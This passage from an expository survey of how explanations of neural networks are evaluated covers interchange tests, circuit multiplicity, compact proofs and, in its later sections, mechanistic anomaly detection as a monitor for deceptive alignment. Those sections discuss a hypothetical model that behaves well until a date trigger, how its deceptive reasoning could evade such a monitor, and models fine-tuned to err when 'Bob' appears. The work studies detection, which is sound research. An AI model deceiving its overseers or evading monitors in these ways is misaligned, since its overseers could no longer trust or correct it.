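Causal scrubbing finds the error too. Let the inputs be 1, 7 and 18, equally likely, so that the network's average output is 1/3 if True counts as 1. For the reference input 7, the first two neurons may each take their activation from 7 or 18, which are both at least 5. The next two may each take theirs from 1 or 7, and the fifth must keep its own. The fifth neuron is then True, and each of the others is True with probability 1/2. The output is True if at least two of those four are True, which has a probability of (6 + 4 + 1)/16 = 11/16. For the reference inputs 1 and 18, at most two neurons can be True, so the output is always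 False. The scrubbed average is

1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48

or about 0.23 instead of 0.33. Early interchange tests changed one node at a time. Later versions allow several at once, and Jenner and colleagues consider this necessary.

### Why an IIA of 100% is not proof

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes IIA as the degree to which an explanation faithfully abstracts a language model. This overstates what IIA measures, even with several simultaneous swaps. IIA compares only outputs, so the explanation may be wrong about any intermediate value that doesn't affect them, like the idle neuron's. Geiger and colleagues proved that perfect IIA implies a valid abstraction, but Jenner and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only explanations reduced to a single intermediate variable. An explanation with several variables may be wrong as a whole even if each variable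 passes separately.

Interchange tests swap in values taken from real runs, so they don't test activations that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that the interchange version of abstraction is the ordinary version restricted to states assembled from such runs. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can also give a false explanation 100% interchange accuracy.

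*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 measures on ten simulated systems, using known explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Measures based on prediction error or shared information did not reliably separate the valid explanations from the broken ones. Measures based on interventions did, but only if the experimenter also intervened on the variables that the explanation leaves out, such as T in the adder. The paper's own measure, the causal abstraction error, includes these interventions and passed every test. This result is less surprising because the same researchers designed both the measure and the benchmark. They also built the alignments by hand, which is rarely possible for a language model.

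### Many explanations that pass the same test

The comparisons so far apply different tests to the same explanation. One can also count how many explanations pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One of these networks has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computes the exclusive-or of its inputs.

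One search started from circuits and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed. Listing every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations gave an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. A second search started from algorithms. It tried only two candidates and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

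Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced these counts, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

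The counts somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, but some differ only on cases that never arise. They read one first-layer neuron as "not both inputs are 1" and another as "neither input is 1". The second can't be true when the first is false, so readings that differ only in what a later gate does with that combination make the same predictions on every ordinary run. Other differences are more serious. The same neuron computes "not both" or "neither" depending on where one divides its activations into 0 and 1.

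Pretrained language models can also contain circuits that perform the same task but share few edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification when all other edges are set to zero, penalising each search for reusing edges already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each had 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Only 11 edges were common to 20 circuits.

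However, the test was easy to pass, because a circuit only had to rank the right name above one wrong name. Chen and colleagues used another search method to compare this kind of target with a stricter one, which required a circuit to match the model's probabilities for all words. The stricter target raised the smallest overlap between two circuits from 6% to 34%, which still left plenty of room for alternatives.

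### When two interpretations are equivalent

Counting explanations also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation fits the network, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure the distance from each implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other, and use the largest of these distances.

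The definition depends on how much detail an interpretation contains. An interpretation that is the whole network has only one implementation, but if an interpretation specifies only which outputs follow from which inputs, every network with that behaviour implements it, and all such networks count as equivalent.

Since nobody can list all implementations, Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. For two networks, the procedure is as follows:

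1. Make a variant of the first network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question.
2. Check whether the variant's internal activations are closer to those of the first network or the second, measured by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same with a variant of the second network, and repeat many times.

If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own parent only about half the time, which gives a congruity near 1. If variants are always closer to their own parents, congruity is 0.

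Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier work had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

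A researcher can use congruity to infer that an explanation of a small model probably also applies to a large one, without knowing what the explanation is. But to make the variants, the researcher must already know which components don't matter, so any mistake in the circuit carries over into the test. The test also wouldn't reduce the thousands of readings of the exclusive-or network to one unless they have the same implementations.

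### Whether several explanations do any harm

Méloux, Portet and colleagues themselves consider the reply that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions. The reply is good as long as the explanations make the same predictions, including about the interventions or inputs that somebody cares about.

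The circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from prompts with rare and common words seem to meet this condition, since they work on each other's prompts. But the tests might have been too weak to detect a difference, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. The same tests found the difference in the six models that used separate components for the two rules.

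*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the opposite result for GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, including the ablation and the score, and obtained circuits from 7,561 combinations. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of its size and main layers. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common located it in late layers.

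Much of this variation comes from circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed 27% of the time, and a third of the circuits had only ten edges and barely performed the task. But Mahale also used Makou and colleagues' own measures to check whether the circuits were right on the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.015 overall and stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Two such circuits predict the model's success rate equally well but differ on which inputs it fails on. This is one task in one small model, so it doesn't refute the reply in general, but it does mean that similar average scores aren't enough to show that two explanations are interchangeable.

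### The measures side by side

The table lists the choices behind each measure and the measure's value for the original adder when the explanation omits the flag. The values have different units, so we can compare only how much they respond to the flag. The large responses come from setting T directly, looking at 7, 7, 7 on its own, or running the adder many times.

| Measure | Interventions allowed | Where compared | Per input or on average | How aggregated | Baseline | Value for the adder |
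|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate causal abstraction, largest error | A chosen list | All variables of the explanation | Per input | Worst input and intervention | None | 25 if only S may be set, 27 if T may be too |
| Approximate causal abstraction, expected error | A chosen list | All variables of the explanation | Per input | Mean over inputs, worst intervention | None | 0.025 if only S may be set, 22.5 if T may be too |
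| Interchange intervention accuracy | Swaps of aligned activations between inputs | Output | Per pair of inputs | Share of exact matches | None | 99.9% |
| Causal scrubbing | All replacements the explanation permits | Loss | On average | Difference in mean loss | Shuffled labels | 100.0001% |
| Circuit faithfulness | Ablation of everything outside the circuit | Task performance | On average | Ratio of means | Everything ablated | 100.1% with zero ablation |
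| Variance explained | None | Activations | Per input | Mean squared error | Average activation | 99.996% |
| Replacement score | None | Paths from input to output | Per input | Share of influence that avoids error nodes | None | 1 on ordinary inputs, 0 on 7, 7, 7 |
| Local error | None, or separate inputs for each part of a step | Each step | Per input | Mean for each step, then summed | None | 0.021 |
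| Bisimulation metric | None | Labels at every step of a repeated process | Between probability distributions | Largest difference, with later steps discounted | None | 0.09 with λ = 0.99, 1 with no discount |

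## Sampling bounds, proofs and the size of an explanation

The adder has only 1,000 inputs, so we could calculate its values exactly. For a larger network, an experimenter can only run a sample of tests, and may find no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were p, the probability of finding no mismatch in n random tests would be (1 − p)^n. This is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n.

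In the adder, one random swap of S in a thousand fails, so 1,000 swaps have a 37% chance of missing the flag. After 1,000 successes, the experimenter could correctly conclude that at most 0.3% of swaps fail, but could not tell whether any do. Seeing a failure with 95% probability takes about 3,000 swaps. Showing that fewer than one swap in a million fails takes 3 million swaps, all of them successful.

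These figures assume that the experimenter chose the explanation and the number of tests beforehand. Someone who tests 100 explanations and reports the best one has 100 chances of getting a good result by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the explanations, which raises the bound from 3/n to 7.6/n.

### Stopping early and choosing tests

Experimenters often look at results as they come in, and may stop when the score looks good or concentrate on suspected failures. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid in either case. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a method, CIF, that allows both. The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how likely each is. CIF then estimates the average of a score between 0 and 1 over these distributions. IIA is one such average.

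CIF gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average. The experimenter can therefore stop at any point, for any reason. The simplest version splits the 5% risk among all possible sample sizes, with smaller shares for larger samples. It uses only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, which makes it very conservative. After 1,000 tests, its margin of error is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval when the sample size is fixed in advance.

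A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. CIF therefore rules out every m for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. If a mismatch scores 1 and no mismatch occurs, the largest bet that Asiaee allows multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + m/2 each time. This gives an upper bound of about 6/n, so being able to stop at any time requires about twice as many tests as the 3/n rule for the same bound.

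To allow adaptive testing, CIF mixes the experimenter's preferred interventions with the original ones and reweights the results. Suppose the original distribution sets the adder's T to 1 in one test out of a thousand, and an experimenter who suspects T sets it to 1 in half of the tests. Each of those tests then gets a weight of about 1/500 and each of the others a weight of 2, so the weighted average still estimates the original quantity. CIF lets the experimenter influence only the interventions and always draws the inputs at random. It can't speed up the search for the flag when the experimenter only swaps S, because those failures depend on the base input.

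Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on GPT-2 small. The first experiment compared the digit network with simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer or merged the 512 into 256. Each test took two images and swapped each of the 256 values between them with probability 0.1. The second experiment used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It copied the activations of a circuit's attention heads from a run on a normal sentence into a run on a corrupted one, and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. The table gives the number of tests needed to establish each claim with 95% confidence.

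| Claim | Estimated score | Tests, simple version | Tests, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the 256 most variable neurons gives an IIA of at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging the neurons into 256 gives an IIA of at least 0.95 | 0.984 | 9,849 | 342 |
| A circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
| The same circuit recovers at least 0.95 | 0.972 | More than 2,000 | 357 |

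The intervals were also reliable when Asiaee simulated an experimenter who checked the result after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

Adaptive testing was less successful. To show that one explanation's IIA was below 0.70, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests, while ordinary random sampling needed 88. To show that another explanation's IIA was at least 0.90, the adaptive sampler needed a median of 3,800 tests and random sampling needed 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs.

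The choice of interventions affected the scores far more than sampling error did. Raising the swap probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the first row's score from 0.990 to 0.689, and at 0.5 none of the simplified networks reached 0.90. The GPT-2 scores also hide some misfit because Asiaee cuts off each sentence's recovery at 0 and 1, so a sentence on which a circuit overshoots the normal behaviour fivefold counts as a perfect match. Asiaee acknowledges that CIF can show that an estimate is reliable but not that it measures the right thing.

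### Statistical tests and guarantees for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had earlier designed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, matched these ideal properties, while the circuits found in trained transformers did so to varying degrees.

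A circuit may also depend on which examples the researcher happened to use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reduces this risk with randomised smoothing, which here means running the circuit search on many randomly altered versions of its dataset and taking the most common decision to include or exclude each component. This guarantees that the decision won't change if someone edits a limited number of examples. But a stable search can still leave out the same important component every time.

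No finite sample covers a continuous range of inputs, such as all the slightly altered versions of an image. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and a circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance across such a range. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

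Hadad and colleagues compared this search with one that checks only sampled inputs, using four sets of images. Depending on the set, 10% to 47% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance over the whole range of inputs, while all the proved circuits did. The proved circuits were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. They made the same comparison for the values that replace the missing components. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance for every replacement in the range.

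A search that removes one component at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, which the network combines by exclusive-or. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one component makes the result wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it right. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, the search can't stop at a circuit from which several components could still be removed together. They also give conditions under which circuits with a combined guarantee for inputs and replacement values stay valid when components are added.

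For language models, researchers can so far verify only single layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the largest error that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can make when words are replaced with synonyms. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the autoencoder's error in any coordinate is typically below 1, about as much as synonyms can change the activations themselves. The errors were larger in later layers. At layer 6, training the autoencoder to reduce the bound lowered it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

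A proof about a smaller network can sometimes replace a proof about the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call a set of input features, such as pixels, an "explanation" if fixing them guarantees the network's answer when the other features change within limits. In their toy example, fixing two of three inputs keeps one output between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22, so the answer can't change. To save time, they merge similar neurons and keep track of the largest error this can cause. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is then also sufficient for the original. The explanation must include many pixels when the merged network is very small, because the error margins are wide, and fewer as that network grows.

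### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They judge the explanation by how close this bound is to the true accuracy and by the length of the proof, which they approximate by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but a very long proof. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation.

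Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. The direct path from input to output has little effect.

A much shorter proof relies on a property of this architecture. The network is right on an input if it is right on every sequence that can be made from the input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

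| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Avoid all combinations of three numbers | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| As above, and approximate the direct path | 63.3% | 2^21 |
| As above, with a cruder bound on the approximation's error | 0.0003% | 2^21 |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows use similar approximations and differ mainly in how they bound the part that the approximations leave out.

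Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets everything the explanation doesn't cover to its most harmful value. For the adder, a proof based on an explanation that omits T has to allow for T being 1 on every input. The network would then always output 0, which is correct only for 0, 0, 0, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0.1%. If the explanation also includes how the network sets T, by testing separately whether each digit is 7, the proof needs 100 checks for the first sum, 190 for the second and 30 for T. These 320 checks replace 1,000 runs and guarantee an accuracy of 99.9%, which is the network's exact accuracy.

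In larger networks, worst-case errors multiply. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) give an example from the four-number networks, in which the attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. Once the part that the explanation covers is removed, the remaining error, computed exactly, is about 1.8. Bounding the matrices one at a time gives about 97, because this method must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. Overestimating by a factor of 2.7 for each matrix is enough to produce this gap. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

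Later work extended the method to other networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) uses a formal proof to explain how the MLP layer works in networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face). Earlier explanations had left this layer as a black box. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on a related family of tasks. Its own explanation gives tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was produced.

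These proofs required researchers to work out a new argument for each type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct the argument automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. As in the pendulum example, the error bound grows because each layer magnifies the existing error and adds a new one. Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron on each input. Keeping only the dominant feature for each neuron in the middle layer of a small language model preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

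### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work on compact proofs, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to bound every interaction between parts of a network, even those that affect the behaviour only by accident. Proving that something has no hidden structure is often very hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, but ARC considers a proof out of reach.

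ARC therefore works on heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. They give a best estimate, which can change when someone finds more structure. A heuristic explanation of the adder that leaves out T would estimate its accuracy at 100%, and lower this to 99.9% once someone points out the flag. The proof that ignores T guarantees an accuracy of only 0.1%, which is correct but useless. The estimate of 100% is much closer to the truth, but it is too high, and nothing in the explanation shows this.

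ARC compares a program that makes such estimates to a proof checker. Both work only with arguments they are given, but the estimator uses them to produce a number instead of accepting or rejecting them. If an argument proves that the true value lies in a certain range, the estimate should lie in that range too.

To measure how good a heuristic explanation is, ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

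An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences and free choices in it, and the remaining surprise measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is given the explanation. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but the two surprises are both in bits, so they can be added.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random but outputs True for all 256 combinations of inputs.

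| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be True as False, so each contributes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs returns True three quarters of the time, which lowers this to 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 more, one for each pair of matching gate inputs, and makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree. This raises the chance of True only to 78.1%, so the step saves barely more bits than it adds. The last step adds seven bits, one for each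 pair of gates, and shows that the two halves always give opposite outputs. One of them must therefore be True, so the OR gate always returns True and the remaining surprise is zero.

We can do a similar calculation for the adder by counting the bits needed to account for all 1,000 outputs. With no explanation, and 28 equally likely outputs, the total is about 4,800 bits. If an explanation leaves out the flag but allows for one error in a thousand, the exceptional output takes about 15 bits and the 999 correct ones take 1.4 bits in total. Including the flag also takes about 15 bits, to specify the input and its output, but the outputs then need no further bits. By this measure, the flag is only just worth including. Surprise accounting therefore gives the number of bits needed to add a variable, but that number doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong answer on 7, 7, 7 would do.

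### How large an explanation has to be

ARC's *AlgZoo* counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. One example network has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation of it has a surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 18 come from checking the signs and relative sizes of various numbers, and 22 from two near-equalities that each hold to about one part in 2,048. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation in training.

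Larger networks are much harder to understand. ARC believes it more or less understands a version with 32 parameters. In a 432-parameter version, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, the researchers worked out what several neurons do. But they could not use this to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with random sampling.

An explanation may also have to be larger than the thing it explains. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, as an example. Those rules might take 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC still hopes that finding an explanation will take no more computation than finding and running the model, but it has only a plausibility argument for this.

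According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm would read it, not a person. Compact proofs and surprise accounting would penalise its size only if a shorter explanation did as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such an algorithm for a simple case. It summarises the distribution of activations with statistics such as means and variances, and uses the weights to calculate how these change from layer to layer. With the same amount of computation, it estimates the average output more accurately than random sampling. But the networks have random weights, so the algorithm doesn't need an explanation of anything they have learned.

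## How much leak anomaly detection can tolerate

Compact proofs and heuristic estimates describe how a network behaves over many inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection uses an explanation to judge one output at a time. It flags an input if the network seems to have produced its output for a different reason than usual, even if both the input and the output look normal.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by ARC's founder Paul Christiano, introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting at information inside a model that its outputs may not show.) Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show. When the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera, the owner wants to know whether this is because the diamond will stay in the vault or because a thief will tamper with the cameras.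 The owner also has trusted data from situations in which the diamond appeared safe and really was. ARC proposes explaining why the model predicts a diamond on camera in the trusted cases, then checking whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction in a new case.

The usual explanation might be that a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light the same way in each frame. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image is just as stable, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. An explanation that covers light and diamonds but not fakes would predict an empty vault, and the mismatch with the image would reveal the theft.

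The quantity that matters is therefore the per-input error. If L(x) is the network's output on input x and H(x) is the explanation's prediction, the detector flags x when

e(x) = d( L(x), H(x) )

is above some threshold. For the adder and the explanation without the flag T, e is 21 on the input 7, 7, 7 and 0 on every other input. Any threshold between 0 and 21 picks out exactly the right input, although 7, 7, 7 looks no stranger than 4, 9, 2.

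The average error in this case is 0.021. An explanation that includes T but is off by 0.021 on every input has the same average error, but no threshold would separate 7, 7, 7 from the other inputs. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation can detect anomalies.

### How many false alarms are affordable

Suppose that anomalies make up a share r of all inputs. The detector flags a share q of the anomalies and, because the explanation leaks, a share F of the ordinary inputs as well. The share of flags that are real is then

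p = rq / ( rq + (1 − r)F )

Solving for F gives

F = q × r(1 − p) / ( (1 − r)p )

Because q is at most 1 and 1 − r is close to 1 when anomalies are rare, the false-alarm rate can be at most about r(1 − p)/p.

For example, suppose an explanation leaks noticeably on 5% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. A million inputs then include 1,000 anomalies and 999,000 ordinary inputs, of which 49,950 cause false alarms. Even if the detector catches every anomaly, only about 2% of its flags are correct. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a chosen share of flags is still correct.

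| Share of flags that must be real | Anomalies at 1 in 1,000 | Anomalies at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.011% | 0.000011% |

These limits apply to the tail error for ordinary inputs, which is how often the misfit exceeds the threshold. Misfits below the threshold do no harm, however common they are. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses anomalies with smaller errors. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trusted inputs with no false alarms. These inputs must be separate from those used to build the explanation or choose the threshold.

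How many flags have to be real depends on what happens after a flag. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the offending input, but if 98% of flags were false, nearly all of the shutdowns and retraining would be unnecessary. In the comments on the post, Christiano described a milder response, in which a flag triggers a slow but trustworthy evaluation. If each evaluation takes few resources, 50 false alarms for every real anomaly may be acceptable. *MAD Agenda*, an online research plan, warns that shutting down an AI could itself be catastrophic if people rely on it for something important.

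### Why the explanation has to leak

A useful explanation must fit ordinary inputs, to limit false alarms, and fail on anomalous ones, so the explanation with the least leak is not necessarily the best. Adding T to the explanation of the adder removes its only error, but the detector then flags nothing, because the explanation also predicts 0 on 7, 7, 7. The detector also flags nothing if the whole network is used as its own explanation. An explanation's quality depends on the gap between its errors on ordinary and anomalous inputs, and nobody can measure the error on anomalous inputs without examples of anomalies.

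*MAD Agenda* describes the goal in similar terms and suggests penalising complexity so that the explanation drops rare mechanisms, but acknowledges that the right penalty is unclear. If a model usually behaves well but is planning something harmful, an explanation of only the good behaviour is simpler but less accurate than one that also covers the exceptions. For the adder, surprise accounting would wrongly favour including the flag, though only narrowly.

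ARC avoids having to choose a single explanation:

1. Find an explanation of the behaviour on trusted data, made up of separate mechanisms.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the share of that behaviour that tampering or other bad mechanisms could have caused.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of the mechanisms, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
4. For a new input, find the sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the output. If it accounts for too little, flag the input.

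Anomaly detection deliberately allows a leak of ε. In the adder, T affects one input in 1,000, or 0.1%. If ε is 0.2%, a sub-explanation may leave out T, so the method flags the input 7, 7, 7, whereas at 0.05% every sub-explanation must include T and the method misses that input.

Harmless mechanisms can be rare too. If a single mechanism handles each input, the method flags every input whose mechanism accounts for no more than ε of the behaviour. Suppose 5,000 harmless mechanisms each handle 0.001% of inputs, and ε is 0.1%. Together they handle 5% of inputs, so the false-alarm rate is 5%, even though the full explanation has no error. ARC gives an extreme example in which a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion. Any of them could then be mistaken for sensor tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller, which requires cleaner trusted data, or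 having the AI choose plans that rely on each mechanism about as often as the trusted data do.

The method also requires sub-explanations to leave out whole mechanisms, like terms of a sum. If they could leave out single inputs, they could always omit the input being tested, and the method would flag every input.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, the ARC researcher Mark Xu was more optimistic about false alarms. He argued that if new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, flagging every mechanism absent from the trusted data would still give a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. This is right for a single mechanism, but not necessarily for all of them together. A standard estimate of the chance that the next input uses a new mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs seen. If 50,000 mechanisms each appear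 once among the million inputs, the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

Filan asked how an AI journalist should react to a rare event, such as the brief armed revolt in Russia that year. Xu hoped the AI would use its usual methods to report it, just as a network that has learned to add can use the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has seen. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how finely one divides a network's behaviour into mechanisms, and ARC has no agreed way to do this.

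### When trusted behaviour includes deception

ARC is interested mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because it expects this to serve some other goal later. The model's deceptive reasoning would help produce the trusted behaviour, so it might be included in the explanation of that behaviour. If it were, the explanation would fit just as well when the model acted against its users.

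Filan described an AI that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50. Xu answered that any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that this check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds. Similarly, if 7, 7, 7 is missing from the adder's trusted data, the explanation may state that T is always 0, which is false on that input. Xu conceded that treating a failed explanation as an anomaly also flags harmless changes, such as the first input dated 2024 after training on earlier dates.

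In the comments on ARC's original post, Vikrant Varma raised the worry about deceptive reasoning. Christiano replied that such a model decides whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and on trusted data it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth", which amounts to ablating the decision with its average value on trusted data. The sub-explanation still accounts for all the trusted behaviour, but it fails to explain the first lie.

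Christiano's answer works only if the decision hardly varies on trusted data. If the model had lied unnoticed on 1% of those inputs, and ε were 0.1%, no sub-explanation could leave out the lying. The trusted data must therefore contain almost no deception, which is hard to guarantee for a model that deceives well.

Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, suspected that a model might have an alien concept of a lasting object that covers both real diamonds and some fakes. Christiano saw no problem as long as some sub-explanation fits the trusted data but not the theft. He asked for a concrete counterexample because he couldn't construct one.

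Christiano also asked whether two distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. One of his examples is a test for prime numbers that checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every x, but so do some composite numbers, such as 561, for a different reason. A small change to the test separates the primes from these composites. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms couldn't be distinguished efficiently, but he had no general argument that such cases can't exist.

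### Tests on "quirky" language models

Researchers have mostly tested the idea without the kind of explanation ARC wants. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes experiments that don't require a principled definition of "reasons" or a human who understands the mechanism. Detectors built without such explanations typically record some of a network's internal features on trusted inputs and flag inputs on which those features are unusual.

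Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

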